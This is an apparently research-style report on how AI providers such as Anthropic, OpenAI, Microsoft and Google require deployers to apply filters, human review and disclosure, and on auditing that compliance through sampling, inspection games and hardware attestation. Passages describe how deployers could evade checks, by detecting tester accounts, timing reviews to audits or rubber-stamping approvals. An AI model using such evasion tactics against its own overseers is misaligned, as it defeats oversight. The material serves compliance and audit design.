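# Checking whether companies that build on AI models apply the safety measures their providers require

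## What AI providers require of deployers, and who can see whether it is done

Companies that develop large AI models sell access to them, and many thousands of other companies use that access to build products such as customer-service chatbots, tutoring apps and software that ranks job applicants. Some of the developers' conditions prohibit certain uses, such as writing malware. Others require the company building the product to add safety measures, such as a filter that blocks harmful text, a qualified person who checks the model's advice before anyone relies on it, or a notice that the user is dealing with AI. It is difficult to check whether companies add these measures, because a model's developer sees the requests that reach its servers but little of what happens before or after.

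A *provider* develops a model and either offers access to it or releases its weights, the numerical parameters that others can download and run. A *deployer* builds a product or service on a provider's model and offers it to others. An *end user* is anyone who uses that product or service or is affected by its decisions. A *required safeguard* is a safety measure that the deployer must apply, by law or as a condition of access. Providers publish their conditions in a *usage policy*.

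The problem of checking mostly concerns three safeguards: content filters, human review and disclosure. A content filter is software that inspects a model's input or output text and blocks, alters or flags some of it. In human review, a person with the relevant knowledge examines an output, and can change it, before it takes effect. Disclosure means telling people that AI produced what they are reading or helped decide their case.

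### From provider to end user

A hypothetical firm sells software for sorting job applications. It sends each CV, with instructions, to Anthropic's model Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and shows the resulting ranking to a recruiter at one of its customers. The recruiter invites some applicants and rejects the others. Anthropic is the provider, and the software firm is the deployer. The recruiter and the applicants are end users, although the applicants never open the software.

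The recruiter is best placed to review the ranking, but works for neither Anthropic nor the software firm. The firm can build a screen where recruiters confirm or change a ranking, and it can require this review in its contract with the customer. After that, it relies on the customer to see that the review happens, much as Anthropic relies on the firm.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who use its apps, to developers, to customers who get Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that contain Claude. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) explains to product teams that the policy binds a company that uses Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud just as it binds a direct customer. However, a provider may see much less of the use of its models than its rules cover. When a cloud company runs the model, the usage records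 start with the cloud company, and the provider receives whatever their agreement allows. When a deployer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the provider receives no usage records.

### Anthropic's policy in detail

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from October 8, 2026 and took effect on November 12. Its additional requirements apply to what Anthropic calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation in any of eleven areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. The policy describes what each area covers. Employment, for example, includes screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, setting shifts or pay, and evaluating a worker's performance. Finance includes a personalised recommendation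 to buy or sell a particular investment, and advice to individuals on what to report in their own tax return.

Anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation must arrange a "qualified human-in-the-loop". The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The review must take place before the advice reaches a person who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic also requires the reviewer to review it "meaningfully", but the policy sets no test for this, such as a minimum time per case or a share of cases that a reviewer should be expected to change. The policy also does not require the deployer to keep a record of the review or send one to Anthropic.

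Deployers must make two kinds of disclosure. They must clearly tell anyone who receives high-risk advice, or is the subject of a decision based on it, that AI was used to produce the advice. Every consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates with outside users must also disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The deployer does not have to name Anthropic or Claude in either case, so an applicant who learns that AI ranked her CV does not learn whose usage policy governed the ranking or which provider she could complain to.

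The high-risk requirements do not include a content filter. In a support article for prospective deployers, *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic recommended using Claude itself to screen for violations and described committed partners as "a second line of defense" behind its own imperfect safety features. The article does not require this screening, so an outsider who finds a Claude-based product without its own filter has not yet found a violation.

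The exclusions narrow the review requirement a good deal. It does not cover general information, such as an explanation of how a treatment works, if nobody applies that information to an individual's circumstances. Nor does it cover internal drafting, research or summarising that stops short of the final recommendation, or carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Where the law permits, paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, or granting a public benefit can also go ahead without a reviewer if the decision is wholly favourable. A partial approval or a reduced amount does not count as favourable.

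These exclusions depend on what people do with an output, which the text of a request often does not reveal. A recruiter who asks a model to summarise fifty CVs and put the most relevant at the top might go on to read all fifty, or might rely on that ranking alone to select candidates. Anthropic may receive identical text in both cases. Even a provider that read every request would often have to guess whether its review requirement applied.

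If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the account. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared this wording with the September 2025 version, which let Anthropic act if it "learned" of a violation. Suspicion is a lower threshold, and the change matters most for safeguards that the provider cannot observe. For example, Anthropic can rarely establish that nobody read a recommendation, but it may suspect this.

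We do not know how often deployers have lost access for skipping a review. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025. Anthropic uses the same tools to enforce its usage policy, consumer and commercial terms, and rules on supported regions, so the total does not show how many bans, if any, were for missing safeguards.

### How the scope has changed

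Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required review and disclosure when businesses gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice, and it required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It banned automated decisions on a person's creditworthiness, employability or eligibility for housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) moved those decisions to a list of seven high-risk categories, which it permitted if a qualified professional reviewed the result. The list also included automatically published media content, which the 2026 version drops.

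This change made the rules harder to check. A provider enforcing a ban on automated hiring decisions needs to find a product that makes them. If the rule instead sets a condition on hiring decisions, the provider must also find out what the recruiter did after the product ranked the candidates.

The most consequential question of scope is whether the requirements cover business software. In 2024, the review requirement covered content for consumers or the general public, as well as decisions about an individual. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the high-risk requirements apply when outputs are "consumer-facing" and not to interactions between businesses, and presented this as a clarification. The firm with the CV software could then have argued that its rankings were exempt because they went from one business to another. The 2026 text has no such limit.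 Its requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, and it lists ranking candidates as a high-risk use.

It is less clear whether Anthropic meant to widen the scope. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, and Cornelißen reports that, according to the company, the duties stay the same and only their triggers become more precise. But read literally, the new version now also covers a large class of products sold to employers, insurers and landlords, where the affected person has no contact with the deployer.

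### The terms of other providers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit the automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas resemble Anthropic's and include employment, housing, credit, insurance, education, medicine, law and migration. For most of them, OpenAI does not specify who must do the review. But tools that give tailored advice for which the law requires a licence need "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies contain no general duty to disclose the use of AI, though they prohibit deceit, impersonation and any suggestion that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

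OpenAI's changelog also records an "App Review", since abandoned, under which developers in early 2022 had to wait for approval. In October 2022 the company ended the wait for developers who complied with its policies, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. So OpenAI once had a list of the products built on its models, which is the starting point for almost any inspection scheme. Its current policies require approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediary platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for companies that only build a model into the features of an ordinary product.

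Microsoft has the most demanding technical requirements. Its *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (version 2.0, April 2025) requires customers to put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs" in every application and to test their applications continuously under appropriate human oversight. Customers must also disclose AI-generated output, decisions and actions so that people are unlikely to mistake them for human ones, and give users a way to report abuse. Customers who violate the code may lose access at Microsoft's discretion. Microsoft's guidance on responsibilities in the cloud makes the customer responsible for review processes and oversight mechanisms in every deployment model.

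Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights if they are made without human supervision in high-risk domains such as employment, healthcare and finance. According to a help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect violations, such as attempts to generate dangerous or illegal content. Those attempts appear in the text of a request, but the text doesn't show whether a human is supervising the decisions.

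Google has handled filters differently from Microsoft. An earlier version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover developers' access to Gemini models, described built-in safety features with adjustable settings. Developers were to lower the settings only where their use required it, and Google could review applications that did. Because this kind of filter runs on the provider's side, the provider can look up its setting. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also exclude products directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, but a provider cannot tell from a filter's setting who a product's audience is.

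Meta's best-known models, the Llama series, are open-weight. Its acceptable use policy for Llama 3 forbids users from presenting outputs as human-made and requires them to disclose known dangers of their system to end users. Meta cannot enforce these conditions by throttling a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

Private exceptions make compliance with all of these texts harder to check from outside. OpenAI grants named partners case-by-case exemptions, Microsoft approves some customers for modified content filtering, and Anthropic adjusts restrictions for certain government customers and runs verification programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A tester who finds a product without the usual restrictions may therefore have found a permitted exception rather than a violation.

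### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Some of these measures are also legal duties in the European Union, though the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) uses "deployer" and "provider" differently. Under the Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, and the provider may be the company that builds the finished system. The firm with the CV software would count as the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer whose recruiters use the software would count as the deployer.

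Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them. If a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, which include hiring and credit, makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that the system is being used. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Breaching Article 26 carries a heavier penalty than the loss of an account, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

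Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so an employer's deadline may be later than the original date.

Unlike Anthropic's usage policy, the duty to keep logs requires deployers to still have records when an inspector arrives. But those records may not cover what the inspector needs to check. A log can show that the software produced a ranking of job applicants at 10:42 and that someone accepted it at 10:43, but not whether that person read the CVs.

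### The traces each safeguard leaves

Whether an outsider can verify a safeguard depends on where it leaves evidence. The table applies to deployers that reach the model through the provider's own servers.

| Safeguard | Trace with the provider | Trace with the deployer | Trace with the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Settings and calls, if the filter is the provider's own; otherwise only indirect signs | Code, configuration, logs of blocked text | Refusals or altered answers to a harmful request |
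| Human review | Usually none | Names, times and edits, if the deployer or its customer records them | Usually none; the person receives only the result |
| Disclosure | An instruction to the model to identify itself, if the deployer relies on one; none for a label in the interface | Interface code, letter templates | The notice itself |

A provider can see almost nothing of a filter that the deployer runs on its own servers. If the filter inspects what users type, it blocks requests before they reach the provider, so the provider cannot distinguish a deployer with an excellent filter from one with harmless customers. If it inspects the model's answers, it acts after they have left the provider's servers, so the provider's records contain the raw answer rather than the one the user read. An end user can test either kind of filter by sending a request that it should stop. But the model may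 also refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline some requests, and the tester cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model.

Anyone can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI by opening the product. Disclosure is harder to check when AI is used in decisions such as hiring. A rejected applicant whose letter doesn't mention AI can't tell whether the employer left out the notice or never used AI. The missing notice is evidence only to someone who knows that a model was involved, which the provider, the deployer and the employer know but the applicant doesn't.

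Human review is the hardest of the three to check, because the only direct records of it are held by the organisation being checked. That organisation decides whether to create the records, and it can create them without doing the review by having someone click "approve" on every item in a list.

For products on a cloud platform, some of what the table assigns to the provider may belong to the platform instead. For open-weight models, the provider's column is empty.

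### Presence, coverage and effectiveness

Someone who asks whether a deployer has a filter is asking only about *presence*, which means that the safeguard exists somewhere in the product. *Coverage* is the share of cases requiring the safeguard in which the deployer applies it. *Effectiveness* is how often the safeguard works when applied. For a filter, this is the share of harmful text it stops; for a review, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer corrects; and for a notice, the share of readers who know afterward that they dealt with AI.

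The share of traffic that a safety filter covers can be misleading when harmful requests are concentrated in the traffic it misses. Suppose a company filters requests from its website but forgets to connect the filter to its mobile app. An auditor who checks only whether the product has a filter would pass it. The website handles 80% of the traffic, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests it inspects. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the filter stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. If people with bad intentions learn about the app and half of all harmful requests come through it, the filter stops only 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, even though the software hasn't changed.

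The providers' rules mix coverage and effectiveness. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review every recommendation before use, apart from the exclusions. The word "meaningfully" adds a requirement that the review be effective, but Anthropic gives no measure of this. Its chatbot rule covers every session but sets no standard for whether users notice a label in the interface. Microsoft's requirement for "strong" controls concerns effectiveness and also sets no numerical threshold.

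Each question also needs different evidence. A single screenshot or look at the code can establish presence, at least on that day. Coverage requires a count of all the cases in which the safeguard should have operated, and for human review only the deployer or its customer normally has that count. Effectiveness requires cases with a known right answer, such as harmful prompts written by a tester or recommendations in which an auditor has planted a mistake. If a chatbot shows its notice in all fifty test sessions, the notice is present and probably appears nearly always on the routes the tester tried. How close to always she can conclude it appears depends on how many sessions she opened and how she chose them.

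## The arithmetic of sampling and penalties

A provider with 100,000 deployers cannot inspect them all, but a small random sample can show whether many of them break its rules. If a share p of deployers break the rules, the probability that n randomly chosen deployers all comply is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5% of deployers break the rules, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

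This works about as well for 100,000 deployers as for 10,000. The number of checks depends far more on how common violations are:

| Share in breach | Chance that 60 checks find nothing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Inspectors from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) took 60 small pieces from each tested lot of beef trimmings to look for a dangerous strain of E. coli. The USDA Office of Inspector General pointed out in *FSIS Sampling Protocol for Testing Beef Trim for E. coli O157:H7* (2011) that if 1% of a lot is contaminated, a sample of that size is more likely to miss the contamination than to find it. FSIS answered that it used the tests to verify plants' safety controls, not to clear individual lots. The Inspector General considered the sample too small for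 verifying controls as well. As plants get better at preventing contamination, inspectors need more samples to find what remains. A provider would likewise need more samples to find the remaining violations as its deployers became more compliant.

A sample also misses most violators. If 5,000 of 100,000 deployers are in breach, 59 checks find about three of them. The rest have a reason to change only if they expect a check and fear the penalty.

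### What a clean sample shows

If n checks find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This bound, called the "rule of three", is the failure rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. A tester who sees a chatbot's AI notice in each of fifty randomly timed sessions can say with 95% confidence that it is missing from fewer than about 6% of sessions.

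The rule assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. If a check recognises only a fraction d of the violations it meets, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d). An auditor who finds no violations among 59 deployers, but would recognise only 60% of missing human reviews, can rule out only violation rates above 8.5%, rather than above 5%.

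Financial auditors have turned this arithmetic into working rules. The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2026), gives sample sizes in its manual for auditing federal agencies for showing that no more than 5% of transactions break a rule. An auditor who finds no deviations needs 45 transactions for 90% confidence and 58 for 95% (the exact figure is 59). To be able to accept one deviation at 90% confidence, an auditor must start with 78 transactions. An auditor who finds a deviation among 45 may not add 33 more and use the rule for 78, because this would give the agency a second chance to pass.

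Under GAO's rule for missing evidence, auditors generally count a selected item as a deviation if they cannot examine it and no alternative procedure shows whether it complied. A deployer checked this way would fail any case for which it had no record of who reviewed the recommendation. Without such a rule, a deployer could improve its results by keeping fewer records.

### Rare failures inside one product

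The formula also applies to repeated tests of a single product. Suppose a chatbot's filter fails in 1% of the chats where it should act. A tester who runs five such chats has about a 95% chance (0.99^5) of missing the failure, and would need to run 299 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A failure that testers rarely see can still affect many users. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. If the hypothetical chatbot has a million such chats a month and its filter fails in 1% of them, it fails 10,000 times a month.

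Some failures are far rarer than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a fine-tuned language model failed 8 times in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 37,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Additional chats are less informative if they resemble each other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on problems generated from templates and found that, for some of the variables, failures were concentrated at a few values. A tester who sends a chatbot fifty versions of the same harmful question may likewise learn little about the filter beyond how it handles that question.

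### False alarms when most deployers comply

A provider might run an automated detector over all its deployers instead of sampling them. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 deployers are in breach, and that the detector flags 90% of violators (its recall) but also wrongly flags 5% of compliant deployers. It would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 violators and 4,900 of the 98,000 compliant deployers, so only 27% of the 6,700 flagged deployers would be in breach.

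The detector is still useful, because a flagged deployer is more than thirteen times as likely to be in breach as an average one. A flag therefore justifies investigating the deployer, but is weak grounds for closing its account. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to act on suspicion, but suspending every deployer this detector flagged would cut off 4,900 compliant customers.

A second check of the flagged deployers would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the detector's. If it were equally accurate, it would correctly confirm 1,620 violators and wrongly confirm 245 compliant deployers as violators, so 87% of the confirmed cases would be actual violations. But a second check that uses the same data as the detector will tend to repeat its mistakes. For example, a toxicology service whose users often ask about poisons may look suspicious to any system that reads only its requests.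 The second check should use different evidence, such as the deployer's own records or a test of the finished product.

### Choosing whom to check

In a simple random sample, every deployer has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the provider groups deployers by type of product, such as hiring tools, medical products and general chatbots, and then draws a random sample from each group. This guarantees that small but important groups appear. In risk-based sampling, the provider does more checks where it expects more violations or greater harm.

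Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 deployers work in high-risk areas, where 11% are in breach, and that 1% of the other 90,000 are in breach. The overall rate is again 2%. On average, a provider that checks 1,000 deployers at random finds 20 violators, while one that checks 1,000 high-risk deployers finds 110. If the provider checks 800 in the high-risk group and 200 among the rest, it finds about 90.

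The provider detects about 20 fewer violations by spreading those 200 checks across the low-risk group, but without the checks it would know nothing about that group, which is 90% of its deployers. It might have classed them as low-risk based on a guess, an old complaint record or their own descriptions of their products. If their violation rate rose from 1% to 5%, the 200 checks would find about ten violators instead of two. Random checks also prevent a deployer from escaping all risk of inspection by describing its hiring tool as a document organiser.

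A provider that reports results from a risk-based sample must weight them. In the example, 9% of the deployers it checked were in breach, but the rate among all deployers is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2%. The USDA's Inspector General recommended focusing on riskier plants and also conducting studies to find out how common contamination was. In 2012, FSIS announced plans to redesign its testing to be more risk-based and to produce ongoing estimates of prevalence.

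### Independence, surprise and a complete list

These calculations assume that each check provides new information. Food Safety, a trade magazine, notes that 60 meat samples give a 95% chance of finding contamination at a rate of 5% only if the contamination is evenly distributed and the samples are random. Software products may violate the rules in clusters because many of them share code. Suppose a provider checks 59 chatbots built by ten agencies, and each agency uses a single template that either includes the notice or omits it. The provider has made only ten independent checks, and if 5% of templates omit the notice, its chance of finding an omission falls from 95% to 40%.

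Checks must also be hard to predict or recognise. A deployer that recognises a tester's account can turn on its filter for that account alone, and one that knows the date of an audit can assign reviewers only for that week. The share of violations that a check detects may then fall close to zero, however many checks the provider makes.

Random selection also requires a list to select from, and GAO tells auditors to test whether that list is complete before they draw a sample. This may be the hardest condition to meet for AI products. In 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and a provider whose model runs on another company's cloud may not know all of its deployers. Auditors can't learn about products missing from the list by sampling known customers, and a deployer that wants to avoid checks has good reason to stay off the list.

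### The penalty needed to deter a violation

Suppose a deployer saves $50,000 a year by skipping human review. The provider audits 2% of deployers each year, and an audit detects a missing review 60% of the time. The deployer's chance of getting caught is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2% a year. If it cares only about average profit, violating the rule pays unless

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > saving.

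The penalty must therefore exceed $50,000 / 0.012, or about $4.2 million. At an audit rate of 20%, a penalty of about $417,000 would be enough. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for deployers, €15 million, exceeds both figures, but for small companies the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition: a company complies if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the sum of the fine and its other losses, such as lost customers. It also argues that regulators gain more from better detection than from higher fines. The formula supports this, because doubling the probability of detection doubles the whole expected cost of a violation, whereas doubling the fine leaves the other losses unchanged.

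The same work gives an example of how repeated audits raise the chance of detection. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and 68.6% over three. The second figure assumes that an auditor who overlooks a deficiency is still 80% likely to recognise it the next time they inspect that control. If instead the auditor's method cannot detect a fifth of all deficiencies, the three-year figure falls to about 63%, and further audits cannot raise it above 80%.

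A provider can spend its audit budget on more audits or on more intensive ones, which detect more violations but cost more. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) includes this trade-off in its model of audits that check whether AI operators have removed people's data from their models. Suppose that inspecting review logs detects 20% of missing reviews, and that an audit with interviews and planted errors detects 60% but costs twice as much. A budget that covers log inspections at 2% of deployers would then cover the more intensive audits at 1%. The chance of detecting a missing review would be 0.4% with the log inspections and 0.6% with the more intensive audits.

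False alarms weaken deterrence because a compliant deployer may be penalized too. If audits wrongly fail 5% of compliant deployers, complying lowers the risk of punishment in an audit by 55 percentage points, from 60% to 5%. The penalty in the first example must then rise to about $4.5 million. All of these figures also depend on auditors reporting what they find. Researchers tested this assumption in field experiments with factory auditors in Gujarat, India.

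### Inspection games

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed, but the inspector chooses it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. If the inspector always checks, the inspectee complies and the checks waste money, but once the checks stop, the inspectee violates the rule and checking becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both act randomly.

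Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who always buys a ticket pays the fare, while one who never does pays, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. These amounts are equal when the chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine. The transport company gains nothing from further checks when the share of passengers without tickets equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.20 per check, the company checks 5% of passengers, and 2% of passengers travel without a ticket.

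The frequency of ticket checks in Munich roughly matched the formula, but the city treasurer said the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how long people travelled.

In the model, a larger penalty can leave compliance unchanged because the inspector responds by checking less, which cancels out the added deterrence. This is known as the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies an inspection game to one AI model auditing another, shows that a larger penalty for the audited side lowers the equilibrium audit rate, while the compliance rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In Munich, a higher fine would still reduce fare dodging, but only because the transport company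 keeps the fines.

A provider's payoffs are less favourable because it loses a customer when it terminates a deployer. Suppose an audit costs $3,000 and detects 60% of violations, and that stopping a violator spares the provider $100,000 in legal and reputational risk. Audits pay for themselves once more than 5% of deployers are in breach. If the provider also loses $80,000 in revenue from each violator it removes, its net gain is only $20,000, and the threshold rises to 25%. If the lost revenue exceeds the avoided risk, the provider has no financial reason to audit.

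The inspector can do better by committing to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an inspectee who can count the visits. If the inspector credibly commits to the right probabilities, the inspectee complies as long as inspections remain. After the last one, it violates whenever it can gain from doing so. If a provider announced exactly one audit per deployer per year, a deployer audited in March could therefore violate without risking another audit until the following January. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection agreement could fix an overall frequency instead of a number of inspections. Then an audit last month would not make one this month any less likely.

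### Checking declarations

Many providers would prefer to let deployers self-certify by signing a declaration of compliance, and to verify only some of the declarations. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a similar problem in finance. A company knows its own profit, but an outside investor can learn it only through a costly audit, which the company pays for. In the simplest efficient contract, the company owes the investor a fixed amount, and the investor audits only if the company reports that it earned too little to pay.

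Townsend then showed that checking such reports at random can be better than checking every one, because the threat of a check keeps companies honest and fewer checks save money. Tax authorities and bank supervisors work partly this way.

Some declarations by deployers fit the model well. A company saves money by claiming an exemption from human review, perhaps because it uses the AI only for internal research, so the provider should check a random share of these claims. But the provider also has to check some declarations of full compliance, because a deployer can sign one without complying, whereas an investor who receives full payment needs no further proof.

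Townsend also assumed that verification always reveals the truth, but an audit of human review may not. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for strategic agents but leaves noisy and partial verification as an open problem.

### Losing access as a penalty

A provider's usual sanction is to cut off the deployer's API access, the connection its software uses to send requests to the model. The penalty is whatever the deployer loses before it can get a replacement running. Suppose that switching providers costs $50,000 in engineering work and lost sales. With the audit and detection rates used above, the expected penalty is 1.2% of that, or $600 a year, while the violation saves the deployer $50,000. Even if the provider audited every deployer and detected every violation, the deployer would still break even in the first year.

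Many deployers already have a replacement model available. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Two popular coding apps and two popular chat apps each used several models, and OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model to use if the first is unavailable. For such an app, losing one provider may require little more than changing a setting. However, OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily, and much of its traffic comes from programming and role-play, so hiring or medical software may be harder to switch to another model.

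Evidence also suggests that customers tend to stay with their providers. Fradkin found persistent demand for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though a Google model cost less and scored higher on a coding test. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. But these figures describe customers who were free to stay, so they don't measure the cost of a forced move. The same work finds that companies usually add suppliers rather than replace them, which makes a forced move cheaper.

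Losing access is therefore a serious threat mainly to deployers that depend on one provider's model, for example because they have spent months adapting their product to it. A deployer that plans to skip a required safeguard can weaken the threat by keeping an account with a second provider.

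## Prototypes that prove a safety filter ran

An audit shows what a deployer did at the time of the audit. In principle, a deployer could instead supply evidence with every answer its product gives, by running its content filter on hardware that signs a record of the program it ran. This signed record is called an *attestation*. Researchers have built prototypes that produce attestations for filters and for safety tests of AI models. Other researchers are trying to replace the trusted hardware with mathematical proofs.

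### How attestation works

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area where a program runs out of reach of the other software on the machine. Suppose a deployer claims that its chatbot passes every answer through a certain open-source filter, and a user wants to check this for one answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. The deployer loads a program that contains the filter into the TEE.
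2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. The program receives the user's message, produces a filtered answer, and hashes the message and answer together. This hash, called the commitment, ties the record to one exchange.
4. The hardware signs the program's hash and the commitment with a key that the deployer cannot read. The company behind the platform, such as Intel or Amazon, vouches for the key with a certificate.
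5. The user checks the signature, compares the program's hash with one computed from the published source code, and hashes her own copy of the message and answer to see whether the result matches the commitment.

The checks in the last step catch different kinds of fraud. The signature check catches a deployer that invents a record, and the comparison with the source code catches one that has weakened the filter. If the deployer attaches a genuine record to a different answer, the commitment doesn't match that answer. The commitment is trustworthy only because the program that computes it is public, since a secret program could skip the filter and hash whatever text the deployer gave it.

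### Proof-of-Guardrail

Deployers rarely want to publish their whole product, since its instructions to the model may be their main trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the product in two. A public wrapper program contains the filter and handles everything that enters or leaves the AI agent, including its use of outside tools. The hardware hashes only the wrapper. The deployer then loads its private agent into the wrapper as secret data, so a user can verify the filter without seeing the agent.

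The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers on its cloud servers. They tried two filters, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3 is a language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

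The researchers tested the scheme's security by acting as a dishonest deployer. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. The signature and hashes are designed to catch this kind of tampering, so the result mainly shows that the researchers implemented the scheme correctly.

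The system slowed both the filters and the agent by 25% to 38%. For example, responding to a prompt from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to a chatbot, took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, because the enclave must hold the filter's entire software environment in memory. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 instead of $8. A company with paying customers could easily afford this, but it might deter a hobbyist.

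The filter was much less reliable than the proof. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54, so 41% of the items it flagged were harmless and it missed 46% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56 out of 1. Jin and colleagues warn deployers against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

The prototype also left part of the filter outside the TEE. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, and acted on the verdict. The attestation covers the wrapper's code but not the computation that produced the verdict, so a user has to trust that the outside service really ran Llama Guard.

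In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask the agent for an attestation during a chat. The commitment in this version covered the answer but not the question, so a user could verify that financial advice had passed through the wrapper but could not use the attestation to prove to anyone else what she had asked.

### Attestable Audits

An attestation would be more informative if it came with evidence of how well the filter works. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to attach a verified test result to an AI model. The method is meant for whole models, but it could also suit filters that are themselves language models, like Llama Guard.

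Their design addresses a conflict between the company that owns the model and the auditor. The company doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the company could then train the model to pass. The protocol has three steps:

1. In preparation, a TEE can compress the company's model so that it fits into limited memory. It publishes an attestation that links the compressed version to the original.
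2. In the audit, the company and the auditor each send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes an attestation binding the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
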